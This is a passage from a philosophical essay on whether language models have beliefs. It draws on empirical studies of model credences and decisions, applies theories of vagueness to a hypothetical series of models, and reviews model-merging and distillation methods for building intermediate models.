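*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal and colleagues, 2025) found that models often bet against their own beliefs, and that even accurate models acted inconsistently. The leniency of Smolin and Wilder's main test may partly explain why their results differ. A general reluctance to bet looks inconsistent when a stated probability is compared directly with a bet, but Smolin and Wilder's method treats it as a high threshold for betting. Yet a model that preferred to bet on outcomes it considered less likely would do badly on either test. Smolin and Wilder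 also included some newer and stronger models.

For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. For instance, if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86. It was much less predictive for weak models. A researcher who asks each model for one number will therefore measure the beliefs of strong models more accurately than those of weak ones, and may exaggerate the difference between them.

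Even a strong fit doesn't show whether the belief belongs to the model as a whole or only to one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five probabilities after each piece. About half the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Much of *z* therefore seems to belong to a particular conversation.

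### A gradient of nine models

These results show that belief talk fits some models better than others, but they don't come from a sorites series. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models from six families and ordered them by their scores on a general capability index. Neighbours in that order can differ in developer, training data and age as well as size. The study included no checkpoints and no untrained network, so it can't show whether the fit improves smoothly or jumps.

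Google's Gemma 3 is the nearest thing to a series, with models of 4B, 12B and 27B. Smolin and Wilder plot the concordance scores without listing them, but they do list how often each model gave a usable answer to all 16 questions. Here are the figures for Gemma 3 and for a larger, older model from Meta:

| Model | Kidney disease | Werewolf | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 81.4% | 100% |
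| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.8% | 63.0% | 79.8% |

Requiring 16 usable answers exaggerates the 17-point gap between the two smaller Gemma models on Werewolf. If failures were independent, the 4B model would score 81.4% with only about 1.3% of its individual answers unusable, and the 12B model's score would correspond to about 0.1%. These figures also measure whether a model follows the required format, which has little to do with belief. Llama's poor results show again that a larger model can rank below a smaller one.

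Smolin and Wilder excluded cases with unusable answers, which may have made the models that produced many of them look better. They also compared the thresholds of three models in detail. Gemma 3 4B followed the stated thresholds least closely, Qwen3 32B came next, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra followed them most closely. General capability would predict this order, but a comparison of three models from three developers can't show the effect of small steps in scale.

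### How good a prediction has to be

Smolin and Wilder conclude that early language models were "not necessarily productively viewed as having beliefs", while highly capable ones behave coherently enough for the description to work. They also suggest that even their weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, because their decisions all vary with *z*, if only loosely. (None of the nine models dates from before 2024, so the remark about early models goes beyond what they tested.)

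Both conclusions can be right if describing models as having beliefs gradually becomes more useful. But a model either meets Goldstein and Lederman's "sufficiently well" criterion or doesn't, and the study doesn't specify what score would meet it.

One option is to count any improvement over chance. Dennett (1991) gives a reason to take this seriously in *Real Patterns*. He describes 900-dot images that start as the same row of black bars and then have some dots changed at random. On his account, the pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the image than a list of every dot. An ideal code needs about 73 bits to record the exceptions when 1% of the dots are changed, and about 730 when 25% are changed. At 50% it needs all 900, so the pattern no longer shortens the description.

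This gives a fairly sharp cut-off, because the saving disappears as the noise approaches 50%. But it would be a very lenient test for models. A model whose decisions followed *z* just closely enough to score 0.51 would count as a believer, although an observer who relied on *z* would be wrong almost as often as one who guessed.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, requires more. He observes that we can predict clams, thermostats and even lightning by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. He argues that a true believer is a system whose behaviour this method predicts "reliably and voluminously". That is closer to what most people mean by a believer, but both adverbs are vague, and Dennett saw no single point in the transition from a thermostat to a system that really represents the world. An interpretationist seems to have to choose between a clear cut-off that is far too low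 and a sensible one that is vague.

Human performance might provide a better standard. People clearly have beliefs, so a model that is as predictable as a person should pass. Smolin and Wilder point out that framing affects people's choices too, and that human beliefs also break the rules of probability. They did not ask people the 16 questions, so nobody knows what score this standard would require. Scores would probably vary widely, since a kidney specialist should be more consistent about kidney disease than someone who knows nothing about it. A human score would also show only what is enough for belief, not how far below it a system could fall and still have beliefs.

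It is also unclear what "voluminously" requires. All 48 questions in the study concern a single yes-or-no unknown, but beliefs guide people in far more kinds of situation. A model might pass here and fail when it has to plan a journey or keep track of a long argument, so a complete standard would have to specify how many kinds of behaviour a belief must predict, as well as how accurately.

### Prediction without possession

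A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that models have beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A spreadsheet that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with whatever threshold the user entered would do almost perfectly on the kidney questions, yet most people would say it believes nothing about the patient. Dennett could reply that the spreadsheet is predictable in only one narrow task, whereas the same language model also handles Werewolf and social science. This is a good reply, but it depends entirely on breadth, the part of his definition that the study tests least.

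Philosophers who require more than prediction for belief usually look inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that belief requires internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for reading beliefs from a model's internals are too fragile for this purpose. They think researchers should start from behaviour.

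In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers avoids the dispute by describing models as having "quasi-beliefs". Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines quasi-belief exactly as interpretationists define belief, but offers it as a new term and not as a theory of what belief is. A sceptic can therefore agree that GPT-5.6 Terra quasi-believes a patient is ill. The new term does not settle the cut-off, since a system still has to be predictable enough to have quasi-beliefs.

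Scientists who attribute degrees of confidence to models seem to mean something stronger. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that these claims are usually literal. They reject two other readings:

- The claims could be shorthand for the probability of the next token. But scientists attribute confidence in all sorts of propositions, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and most of these have nothing to do with tokens.
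- The claims could refer to useful numbers that researchers extract from a model, whatever its real state. But many of these researchers want to make models honest, and they worry that a model might merely imitate someone whose confidence is well judged. That worry makes sense only if they think the model has a confidence of its own to report.

The claim that a model has credences can be meant literally and still be false. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. For example, a model's skill at navigating a simulated space might come from degrees of confidence about where things are, or from statistical patterns in text. Even a probe that separates true sentences from false ones might be detecting something other than belief, such as a desire that correlates with truth.

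They also doubt the three usual ways of measuring credences. When a model states its confidence, the number depends partly on chance. Asking many times and counting the answers reduces the effect of chance, but the counts depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If a model gives "yes" three times the probability of "no" at a temperature of 1, it will say "yes" 75% of the time. With the same parameters, it will say "yes" 90% of the time at 0.5 and 63% of the time at 2.

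The remaining method reads the probability of "yes" directly. But a model can also answer "sure" or "absolutely", and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

Smolin and Wilder's method meets some of these objections. It combines up to 16 answers, so the randomness of any one of them matters less, and it samples them all at a temperature of 1, which Keeling and Street consider the least arbitrary choice. It also shows that stated probabilities help to predict decisions, so they have some connection to the rest of a model's behaviour.

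Keeling and Street distinguish two kinds of credence: internal states that help to cause behaviour, and numbers used to make sense of an agent's choices, which is how economists often treat credences. They think scientists mean the first kind. The deeper objection is still that *z* is much closer to the second, because an observer calculates it from the answers. To connect the two, researchers would have to find a state inside the model that tracks *z*, alter it, and check that the stated probabilities, screening decisions and bets all shift together.

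## What theories of vagueness say about the series

If "has beliefs" is vague, even complete measurements of a model family might not settle which of its models have beliefs. Theories of vagueness differ on how the term applies to models between a clear believer and a clear non-believer.

An invented series of eleven models, M10 to M0, makes the theories easier to compare. M10 clearly has beliefs and M0 clearly has none. We assume for now that only one measurable quality matters, that the models' scores for it fall in steps of ten from 100 for M10 to 0 for M0, and that everyone knows the scores. Steps of ten points are too large for a real sorites series, but the theories would apply in the same way to a thousand steps of 0.1 points.

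### A hidden cut-off

Epistemicists think that "has beliefs" has a sharp cut-off and that vagueness is just our ignorance of where it is. Suppose the cut-off falls between M6 and M5. The step of the sorites argument from M6 to M5 is then false, because M6 has beliefs and M5 doesn't, and the other nine steps are true. Epistemicists can therefore keep ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false. The best-known of them, Williamson (2016), says that vagueness is a problem about knowledge, not logic.

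Wright (1995) notes in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that epistemicists must explain why nobody can find the cut-off. Williamson's explanation is that knowledge needs a margin for error. Someone who looks at a jar might judge that it holds at least 500 beans. If it holds exactly 500, she is right by luck, since she would have judged the same if it held 499. She can know that it holds at least 500 only if it holds comfortably more.

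The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the principle for vague words. If two cases differ only slightly, and someone knows that the word applies to one, then it also applies to the other. For the models, the argument runs:

1. Suppose someone knows that M6 has beliefs.
2. M5 is only slightly different, so M5 must have beliefs too.
3. But M5 is below the cut-off and has none.
4. So nobody knows that M6 has beliefs, although it does.

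By similar reasoning, nobody can know that M5 has no beliefs. The principle doesn't bring back the paradox, because it applies only to what someone knows. If someone knows that M7 has beliefs, it follows that M6 has them, but not that anyone knows this, so the principle can't be applied again to show that M5 has them.

Unlike the bean-counter, who doesn't know the number of beans, people here know that M6 scores 60 but don't know exactly what "has beliefs" means. Williamson thinks that a word's cut-off depends on how people are disposed to use it. If they used "belief" slightly differently, the cut-off might fall between M7 and M6, and nobody would notice. Someone who says that M6 has beliefs is therefore right by luck, and Williamson holds that knowledge can't depend on this kind of luck. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, mostly grant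 that there are sharp cut-offs but deny that this requirement on knowledge explains why we can't find them.

The main problem with epistemicism is that it is hard to see what could fix an exact cut-off, since nobody uses "belief" that precisely. Williamson replies that no theory lets us calculate a word's meaning from how people use it, so it is unfair to demand this of his. He thinks a statement is false by default when usage supports it and its denial equally. A model that people were equally inclined to call a believer and a non-believer would therefore have no beliefs. This explains how there could be a cut-off, but gives little reason to think there is one.

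A better reason is that someone who bets against each of the ten steps being the cut-off seems bound to lose one bet, because M10 has beliefs and M0 has none. The steps' chances of being the cut-off must add up to 100%, which averages 10% per step. With a thousand steps the average is 0.1%, which is easy to mistake for zero. But this argument will persuade only people who already accept that the change happens at a single step.

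### Many admissible cut-offs

Supervaluationists think that nobody has settled exactly where "has beliefs" stops applying. There are many admissible ways to draw the line, called sharpenings, and none is uniquely correct. In the best-known version of the view, which Kit Fine developed in 1975, a statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

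Suppose there are ten sharpenings for the eleven models, one for each pair of neighbours:

| Statement | Sharpenings on which it is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| M10 has beliefs | 10 | True |
| M7 has beliefs | 7 | Neither |
| M7 either has beliefs or doesn't | 10 | True |
| If M4 has beliefs, so does M7 | 10 | True |
| If M6 has beliefs, so does M5 | 9 | Neither |
| If any model has beliefs, so does the next one down | 0 | False |
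| Some model has beliefs and the next one down doesn't | 10 | True |

The tolerance premise is false because every sharpening draws a line somewhere in the series. But no single step is false, because any two neighbouring models fall on the same side of the line on nine out of ten sharpenings.

The drawback is that the last statement in the table is true although no pair of models makes it true. Supervaluationists reply that two claims sound alike here. The first is that there is a last believer, which is true. The second is that there is a particular model of which it is true that it is the last believer, which is not true. Only the second would mean that belief has a sharp boundary. Similarly, someone can need a taxi without needing any particular taxi. The comparison helps, but "needs" is well known for behaving this way and "there is" is not. Rosanna Keefe, a leading supervaluationist,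 accepts the oddity because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals.

On Fine's earlier view, each of the eleven models either has beliefs or doesn't. Together, these eleven claims imply a cut-off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fine (2020) still thinks nobody can deny any one of the claims, but he now denies the combination. On his new view, M5 is not a borderline case in its own right. Someone who goes through the whole series must withhold judgment somewhere, but there is no particular model on which she must do so. Williamson objects that this view requires giving up too many ordinary inferences.

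### Degrees of truth

Degree theorists think a statement can be partly true. They might give "M10 has beliefs" a truth value of 1, "M9 has beliefs" a value of 0.9, and so on down to 0 for M0. The 0.9 means that "M9 has beliefs" is nearly, but not completely, true. It is not the probability that M9 has beliefs, or M9's credence in anything.

On a common rule, "if A, then B" is completely true when B is at least as true as A. Otherwise its value is

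1 − (value of A − value of B).

For "if M10 has beliefs, so does M9", this gives 1 − (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, and the other nine steps have the same value. A general claim is usually only as true as its least true instance, so the tolerance premise is also true to degree 0.9. That would explain why people find the premise tempting.

The small losses add up over the series. One step takes us from a statement with a value of 1 to one with a value of 0.9, a second takes us to 0.8, and after ten steps the value is

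1 − (10 × 0.1) = 0.

With a thousand steps, each would be true to degree 0.999, and the result would still be 1 − (1,000 × 0.001) = 0.

Degree theorists disagree about whether the argument is valid. "M9 has beliefs" and "if M9 has beliefs, so does M8" are both true to degree 0.9, but "M8 has beliefs" is true only to degree 0.8. If a valid argument's conclusion must be at least as true as its least true premise, this argument is invalid. If validity only requires that completely true premises lead to a completely true conclusion, the argument is valid, but its premises are not completely true.

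The simplest version of the theory gives strange results for combined statements. It assigns "A and B" the lower of the two values, and "not A" 1 minus the value of A. "M5 has beliefs and M5 has no beliefs" is then half true. "M4 has beliefs and M7 has none" gets 0.3, although M7 is the better candidate for having beliefs. The best reply is to combine the values differently. In Dorothy Edgington's version they behave more like probabilities, so a contradiction gets 0, and so does the claim about M4 and M7. M7's value of 0.7 is then close to the supervaluationist's result that M7 has beliefs on seven sharpenings out of ten.

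Another problem is false precision, since nothing seems to make M7's value 0.7 rather than 0.71. A degree theorist can answer that the numbers are only a model of vagueness, the way a many-sided polygon is a good model of a circle.

### Standards that shift along the way

Contextualists focus on the person who judges the series. A researcher who starts at M10 and works down, saying whether each model has beliefs, will say yes at the start and no at the end, so she has to switch somewhere. Diana Raffman suggested in 1994 that the judge's standard shifts at the moment she switches. If the researcher first says no at M5, she will now also be inclined to say no to M6, and perhaps M7, although she has just said yes to both. She therefore never applies a single standard that separates M6 from M5.

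This predicts that if she turned round at M5 and went back up, she would keep saying no to some models she had accepted on the way down. Raffman and two psychologists later confirmed this in an experiment on how people judge a sorites series. On this view, the tolerance premise seems true because people confuse it with a weaker claim, that two neighbours get the same verdict when someone considers them together.

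The obvious objection is that the paradox doesn't need a judge. Anyone can write down the ten steps and insist on one standard for all of them. Jason Stanley suggested doing this with the word "too", which seems to hold the standard fixed: "If M10 has beliefs then M9 does too, and if M9 does then M8 does too", and so on. Raffman replied that such wording doesn't always hold the standard fixed, because we can say "That elephant is big, and so is that flea." But we judge elephants and fleas by different standards because they are different kinds of animal, and we have no such reason to change standards between M9 and M8.

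Raffman now defends a different theory, which avoids this problem. She thinks a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places, even in one fixed context. One competent speaker might stop applying "has beliefs" after M6 and another after M4. Neither is mistaken, because every stopping place is arbitrary. But each way of using the word has a last model that counts as a believer, so the tolerance premise is false on all of them. If she is right, two well-informed people can disagree about whether M5 has beliefs without either being wrong.

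### Borderline cases of borderline cases

The example treats M10 as the only clear believer and M9 as a borderline case. In a series of a thousand models, it would be as hard to say where the clear believers end as where the believers end. Some models would be borderline cases of "borderline case", much as some moments in the evening are neither clearly day nor clearly twilight. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it is a problem for any theory that replaces one sharp line with two.

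Supervaluationism seems to have this problem. M10 has beliefs on all ten sharpenings and M9 on only nine, so there is a sharp line between models that truly have beliefs and those for which the matter is unsettled. Supervaluationists can reply that "admissible" is vague too, so it may be unclear whether a line between M10 and M9 is an admissible sharpening. Degree theory has a similar line between complete truth and everything below it. Nicholas Smith, who defends degree theory, answers that this problem is separate from vagueness and needs its own solution.

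Epistemicism copes better with higher-order vagueness. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of 'Vagueness'*, says that his explanation of our ignorance predicts it. If the cut-off is between M6 and M5, M7 is the lowest model that anyone can know to have beliefs. But to know that M7 is knowable, a person would again need a margin for error, so M6 would have to be knowable too, and it isn't. The lowest model that anyone can know to be knowable is therefore M8. Each further layer of knowledge moves the limit up by another model, so people can't find the edge of the clear cases, just as they can't find the cut-off itself.

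This may not be a decisive advantage. In Williamson's formal framework, a claim is definitely true at one point if it is true at every point suitably close to it. *Can vagueness cut out at any order* notes that he designed the framework for supervaluationists to use as well.

Some philosophers doubt that higher-order vagueness exists, because ordinary speakers never talk about borderline borderline cases. Its defenders reply that people seldom say "a million million" either, though the phrase makes sense. Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, argues that those who call higher-order vagueness incoherent or illusory have confused it with another kind of borderline borderline case. If higher-order vagueness is real, sorting models into "believers", "borderline cases" and "non-believers" will not end the dispute, because people will disagree about two lines instead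 of one.

### When several capacities count

The example has so far treated belief like height, with a single score that settles everything. But accounts of belief pick out several capacities, and a model can be strong in one and weak in another. Suppose that each model's score is the average of two others, one for giving steady answers and one for having an internal signal of what is true. M6 might get 90 for steadiness and 30 for its internal signal, an average of 60. M5 might get 20 and 80, an average of 50. Sharpenings can now differ over which capacity counts as well as where the line falls:

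| What a model needs in order to have beliefs | M6 | M5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steadiness of at least 50 | Yes | No |
| Internal signal of at least 50 | No | Yes |
| Average of at least 55 | Yes | No |
| At least 50 on both | No | No |
| At least 50 on either | Yes | Yes |

With only one score, every sharpening agreed that if M5 has beliefs, so does M6. With more than one score, some sharpening counts M5 as a believer but not M6, so even the order of the series is unsettled. This is awkward for degree theories that give each model a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty with colours. If two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, there may be no answer to which is redder.

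Epistemicists also face a harder task, because the way people use "belief" would have to fix an exact weight for each capacity as well as a cut-off.

M6 and M5 are also no longer close neighbours, although their averages differ by only ten points. Only one of them is very steady, so it would be reasonable to call only that one a believer.

All five sharpenings may be admissible if "belief", like Égré's example "intelligent", leaves open which qualities matter, but many philosophers don't think it does. Someone who holds a representational account would say that the first row of the table is a mistake about what belief is, not an acceptable way to make the word precise. Part of the disagreement about M6 and M5 may therefore come from a dispute about what belief is, in which one side could be right, and only the rest from vagueness.

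### In-between believing

People can be borderline cases too. Schwitzgebel (2001), in *In-Between Believing*, argues that it is often not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that they don't. In one of his examples, a man knows the name of someone who lives near him at college, and decades later can't recall it at all. For years in between, he can remember it in some situations but not in others.

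A second example comes from Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. Juliet is a philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her, and she is surprised when they make good comments. Schwitzgebel thinks a yes or no can be good enough for some purposes. We can say that she believes the races are equally intelligent if we want to know which side she will take in a debate, but that she doesn't if a black student wants to know whether to take her class. A full answer has to describe how she tends to think and act in different situations.

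Schwitzgebel had earlier doubted that representational accounts could handle such cases, but in the paper about Juliet he argues that all the leading accounts of belief allow for them. Each defines belief by a role with several parts, such as prompting certain statements, guiding action and supporting inferences, and a state can play some parts without the others. Some representationalists say that a belief is a sentence stored in a "belief box", which suggests that it is either in or out. Schwitzgebel thinks this is a fault of the metaphor, not a consequence of the theory. In Pythia 1.4B, the internal signal was usually right even when the model's answer was wrong, so the signal seems to play only part of the role.

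Some philosophers say instead that Juliet believes in equality but has habits that conflict with her belief. Others say that she doesn't believe in it, that she goes back and forth, or that she has two contradictory beliefs. Archer (2018), in *Why 'believes' is not a vague predicate*, takes the first view of such cases and rejects in-between belief altogether. She argues that a belief helps to explain someone's behaviour but is also what that person takes to be true. In her view, the idea of vague belief can't account for how people decide what to believe or how they know what they already believe.

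Archer may be right about Juliet, whose considered opinion is clear. But Archer's argument appeals to the point of view of someone who can reflect on what is true. That ability presumably develops gradually in children, and it might also develop gradually across a series of models. If so, "believes" could still have borderline cases among the children or models that only partly have the ability.

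Keefe (2026), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, argues that it is better to accept a vague threshold for belief than to require certainty. Some philosophers hold that believing something means having a credence of 1, since any lower threshold looks arbitrary. There is no good reason, for example, to choose 0.75 over 0.749. Keefe replies that people are almost never completely certain, so on this view they would have almost no beliefs. She also thinks that belief depends on more than confidence, just as a heap depends on how the grains are arranged as well as how many there are. For models, requiring perfectly steady answers would likewise give a sharp cut-off, but people would probably fail to meet it.

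*Vague beliefs and reasoning* (2026), Keefe's article for the Aristotelian Society, argues that vague beliefs are common, varied and important. She uses "vague belief" to mean a borderline case of belief, not a belief about something vague. Someone can clearly believe that Bruno is tall, even though "tall" is vague. Keefe argues that recognising vague beliefs helps us understand how we ought to reason.

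The earlier article shows one way this might work. Someone who writes a carefully researched book believes each claim in it but also believes that at least one of them is wrong. Keefe thinks this can be rational, and that we should be cautious about combining many of our beliefs. If the writer gives each claim a credence of 0.99 and the claims are independent, her credence that five claims are all true should be about 0.95, but for a hundred claims it should be about 0.37. Keefe compares this to a sorites series, where a few steps are harmless but many are not.

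### Borderline about one thing or about everything

Juliet is a borderline believer in one proposition, but she clearly believes thousands of others. The puzzle about M5 is whether it has any beliefs at all.

It may seem that a model can clearly have beliefs only if there is at least one thing that it clearly believes. On a supervaluationist view, that is not so. Suppose M5 gives steady answers about the capital of France but has no internal signal that they are true. With penguins it is the other way round. It has an internal signal that they can't fly, but its answers change with the wording. Suppose also that there are only two admissible sharpenings, one that counts steady answers and one that counts internal signals:

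| Statement | If steady answers count | If internal signals count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 believes that Paris is the capital of France | True | False | Neither |
| M5 believes that penguins can't fly | False | True | Neither |
| M5 believes at least one of these things | True | True | True |

M5 then clearly has beliefs, although there is nothing it clearly believes. A degree theorist could avoid this odd result. If the first two statements each have a value of 0.5, and "at least one" is only as true as the truer of the two, the third also has a value of 0.5. Davidson, who denied that beliefs can exist in isolation, would object to both calculations.

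A system could also be a borderline believer in everything. In his paper on superficialism, Schwitzgebel argues that conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised or silently agreeing, are central to what we care about when we say that someone believes something, and concludes that a system without them could be a borderline believer at best. If he is right and M10 is not conscious, then M10 is at best a borderline case even for "Paris is the capital of France", however steady its answers are, and more training would change that only if it made M10 conscious.

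The series would then run from models that clearly have no beliefs to borderline cases. With no clear believer at the top, the downward sorites argument would lose its first premise. The paradox would still arise for belief*, Schwitzgebel's substitute for belief that leaves out consciousness. If nobody knows whether M10 is conscious, part of our uncertainty about it is ordinary ignorance, which a theory of vagueness can't remove.

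## What a smooth rise or a sudden jump would show

A smooth rise with size or training in the capacities behind belief would not by itself show that "has beliefs" is vague, and a jump would not by itself show that the phrase has a sharp cut-off at that point. Both inferences need extra premises, and measurements of models can supply only some of them.

### From smooth to vague

Height is continuous, but "over two metres tall" is a precise description. Someone who grows from 1.9 to 2.1 metres passes through every height in between, and the description starts to apply at an exact point.

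*Vague Naturalness as Ersatz Metaphysical Vagueness* (Sud 2018) describes a common view on which it is unsettled which precise property "bald" refers to, such as having fewer than 50,000 hairs or fewer than 50,001. Similarly, if models' consistency in answering reworded questions rises smoothly with scale, "has beliefs" could refer to any of many precise properties, such as answering 70% of reworded questions consistently, or 71%. The phrase is vague only if neither the use of "belief" nor the nature of belief determines which one it refers to.

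The way people use a word can set a cut-off on a smooth scale. People mature gradually, but many countries make them legal adults on their eighteenth birthday. No law or custom sets a cut-off for belief, though epistemicists think that ordinary use of the word "believe" has already fixed one that nobody can find.

A cutoff can also occur naturally. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives the example of a disease's reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. It can take any value, but an outbreak dies out when it is below 1 and spreads when it is above 1. At 0.9, a hundred cases lead to 90 new ones and then 81, while at 1.1 they lead to 110 and then 121.

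Belief might have a threshold like this. Suppose that when a model changes one answer, it tends to change related answers to fit. If each change causes fewer than one further change on average, the revision soon stops, but if it causes more than one, the revision can spread through all the model's answers on a subject. Someone who agrees with Davidson that beliefs exist only as part of a coherent system could put the cut-off for belief at an average of one, even if the average rose smoothly from model to model. This is speculation, but it shows why a smooth rise wouldn't rule out a sharp cut-off.

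A tempting sorites argument is better understood as a symptom of vagueness than as its definition. Some philosophers define a vague word as one that can generate a sorites argument, and on that definition a smooth series would be strong evidence of vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the definition is probably wrong. Most philosophers think the argument contains a mistake, even if they disagree about what it is. Once everyone understood the mistake, the argument might stop looking convincing, but "old" would still be vague.

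### From sudden to sharp

A jump looks like a good place to draw a line, and the philosopher David Lewis gave a reason to think that the meanings of words tend to follow such lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, Lewis thought that some properties are more eligible than others to be what we refer to because they are more natural. For example, people used the word "gold" long before they knew about atoms, and they sometimes applied it to pyrite. We don't conclude that the word meant "gold or pyrite". The element was the better candidate because pieces of gold have much in common with one another and little with pyrite.

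The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* mentions a possible measure of a class's naturalness, the size of the gap between its members and everything else. Suppose six models score 10, 14, 18, 82, 86 and 90 on some capacity. A line dividing the third from the fourth leaves a gap of 64 points, while a line anywhere else leaves a gap of only 4. If the scores were 10, 26, 42, 58, 74 and 90, every line would leave a gap of 16, so none would stand out.

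On a smooth scale, it is hard to see how any cut-off could be more natural than its neighbours. The same entry discusses this problem for mass, where a few ranges could be especially natural only if some units of measurement were privileged. "Over 100 kilograms" is a tidy boundary only in kilograms, since in pounds it is "over 220.46". Similarly, "consistent at least 70% of the time" is tidy only because we count in tens.

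Philosophers often summarise Lewis's view as "meaning is use plus naturalness". *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* disputes this reading and calls the formula a fallible heuristic, not a theory. The formula is still a useful reminder that a jump alone can't settle what a word means. If nearly everyone confidently credited beliefs to models far below the jump, that would be a reason to draw the line for belief elsewhere.

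A more ambitious argument would rule out vagueness altogether. Sud finds versions of it in debates about consciousness, personal identity and morality. Applied to belief, it holds that three claims can't all be true:

1. It is unsettled whether some model has beliefs.
2. Having beliefs is a perfectly natural property, one of the basic divisions in the world.
3. The world itself is never vague. Only our words and our knowledge are.

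If the third claim is true, whether the model has beliefs must be unsettled in the way that whether a balding man is bald is unsettled, because "has beliefs" could refer to any of several precise properties. But if one of those properties were perfectly natural, the phrase would refer to it, and the model's status would be settled. So anyone who accepts the second and third claims must reject the first.

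Sud replies that "perfectly natural" may itself be vague. If so, which of the precise properties is perfectly natural could be unsettled, and all three claims could be true. The second claim is also hard to accept for belief. A jump in test scores might make one cut-off more natural than its rivals, but it would hardly show that belief is as basic as electric charge.

Even on Lewis's view, the jump has to be in something that belief requires. The sharpest rise in the Pythia models was in completing a repeated string, which no account of belief treats as essential. Other capacities may jump at different model sizes or not at all. Suppose that steady answers appear suddenly at 2 billion parameters and an internal signal of truth at 6 billion. A model with 4 billion has steady answers but no internal signal of truth. The cut-off is at 6 billion if belief requires both and at 2 billion if either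 is enough, so two sharp jumps can leave a wide range of borderline cases.

A word can also be vague because of borderline cases that are possible but don't exist. In a village where every man has either a full head of hair or none, "bald" is easy to apply but still vague, because a man with thinning hair could move in. Similarly, even if every existing model scored below 20 or above 80, "has beliefs" would still be vague as long as a model could score 50 and would be a borderline case.

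### Filling the gap

Researchers could try to build the missing models, most simply by retraining a model and saving more checkpoints around the jump. But scores may not rise steadily across those checkpoints. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that scores often fluctuate during training, both on whole tasks and on single examples. A model could get a question right at one checkpoint, wrong at the next and right again at the one after. If belief depended on that answer, the training run would have several cut-offs.

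Another way is to blend two models. If models A and B have the same architecture, we can take a weighted average of their parameters:

parameters of the blend = (1 − λ) × parameters of A + λ × parameters of B.

When λ is 0, the blend is A, and when λ is 1, it is B. Raising λ by 0.001 at a time gives 999 models in between. The probabilities that a network gives to words vary continuously with its parameters, so on a continuous score this series has no gaps, however different A and B are. (Computers round numbers, so the steps can't be infinitely small.)

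The models in the middle may not work, however. *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training* (2023) reports that blends of Pythia 1B's checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 20,000 predicted text worse than the two originals did, a problem called an error barrier. Later pairs had no barrier. Averaging recent checkpoints began to improve the model only after about step 8,000. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) reports that, in a different model, averaging the last four checkpoints worked about equally well at five different spacings. Blending therefore seems to work best late in training, when a model is changing least, but many of the most interesting changes happen early.

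Blends of models with different random seeds do much worse, partly because two networks can do the same thing with their parts in a different order. Imagine two identical offices whose staff sit at different desks. If we averaged the job descriptions desk by desk, we would get an office where nobody could do their job. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, therefore line up the parts first. They rearrange and rotate both networks in ways that leave their behaviour unchanged, and adjust the rotations until the blends predict text well. The table gives the barrier, which is how far the loss of the worst blend exceeds the average loss of the two originals:

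| Pythia models | Plain blend | Blend after lining up the parts |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 9.89 | 0.86 |
| 160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| 410M | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| 1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |

An extra loss of 4.60 makes the typical probability of the correct token about a hundred times lower, while an extra 0.23 lowers it by only about a fifth. So if two models of the same size ended up on opposite sides of a jump because of their seeds, researchers could probably build a row of working models between them. Li and Shen measured only how well the blends predict text, so their results don't show whether an ability would fade gradually along the row or vanish at one point. Their method also worked less well on OLMo 7B than on Pythia 6.9B.

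This kind of blending mainly works for models with the same dimensions, so it can't fill the gap between 410M and 1B. Kangaslahti, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation*, found a way to make intermediate sizes:

1. Start with a large model, such as Qwen3 4B, and remove about half of its layers.
2. Train the smaller model to imitate the large one, so that each remaining layer does the work of the group of layers it replaces.
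3. Put the original groups back one at a time, without any further training.

Each replacement gives a slightly larger model. If a model has 32 equal layers and each group has two of them, each replacement adds about 3% of the full model's size. Average accuracy on ten classification tests rose smoothly from the smallest model to the largest, and the intermediate models did about as well as models the researchers had trained separately at those sizes. The method also worked with Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B. Scores rose less smoothly on tasks that required the model to write out an answer. Removing layers without the training in the second step caused a steep drop in performance.

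The sizes of these models come much closer to forming a sorites series than those of the released Pythia models. Like a 12B model with some of its parameters set to zero, these models don't show what would happen if a new model were trained at each size. But the paradox needs only a row of possible systems with small differences between neighbours, however they were made. The next step would be to test these models for steady answers and internal signals of truth.

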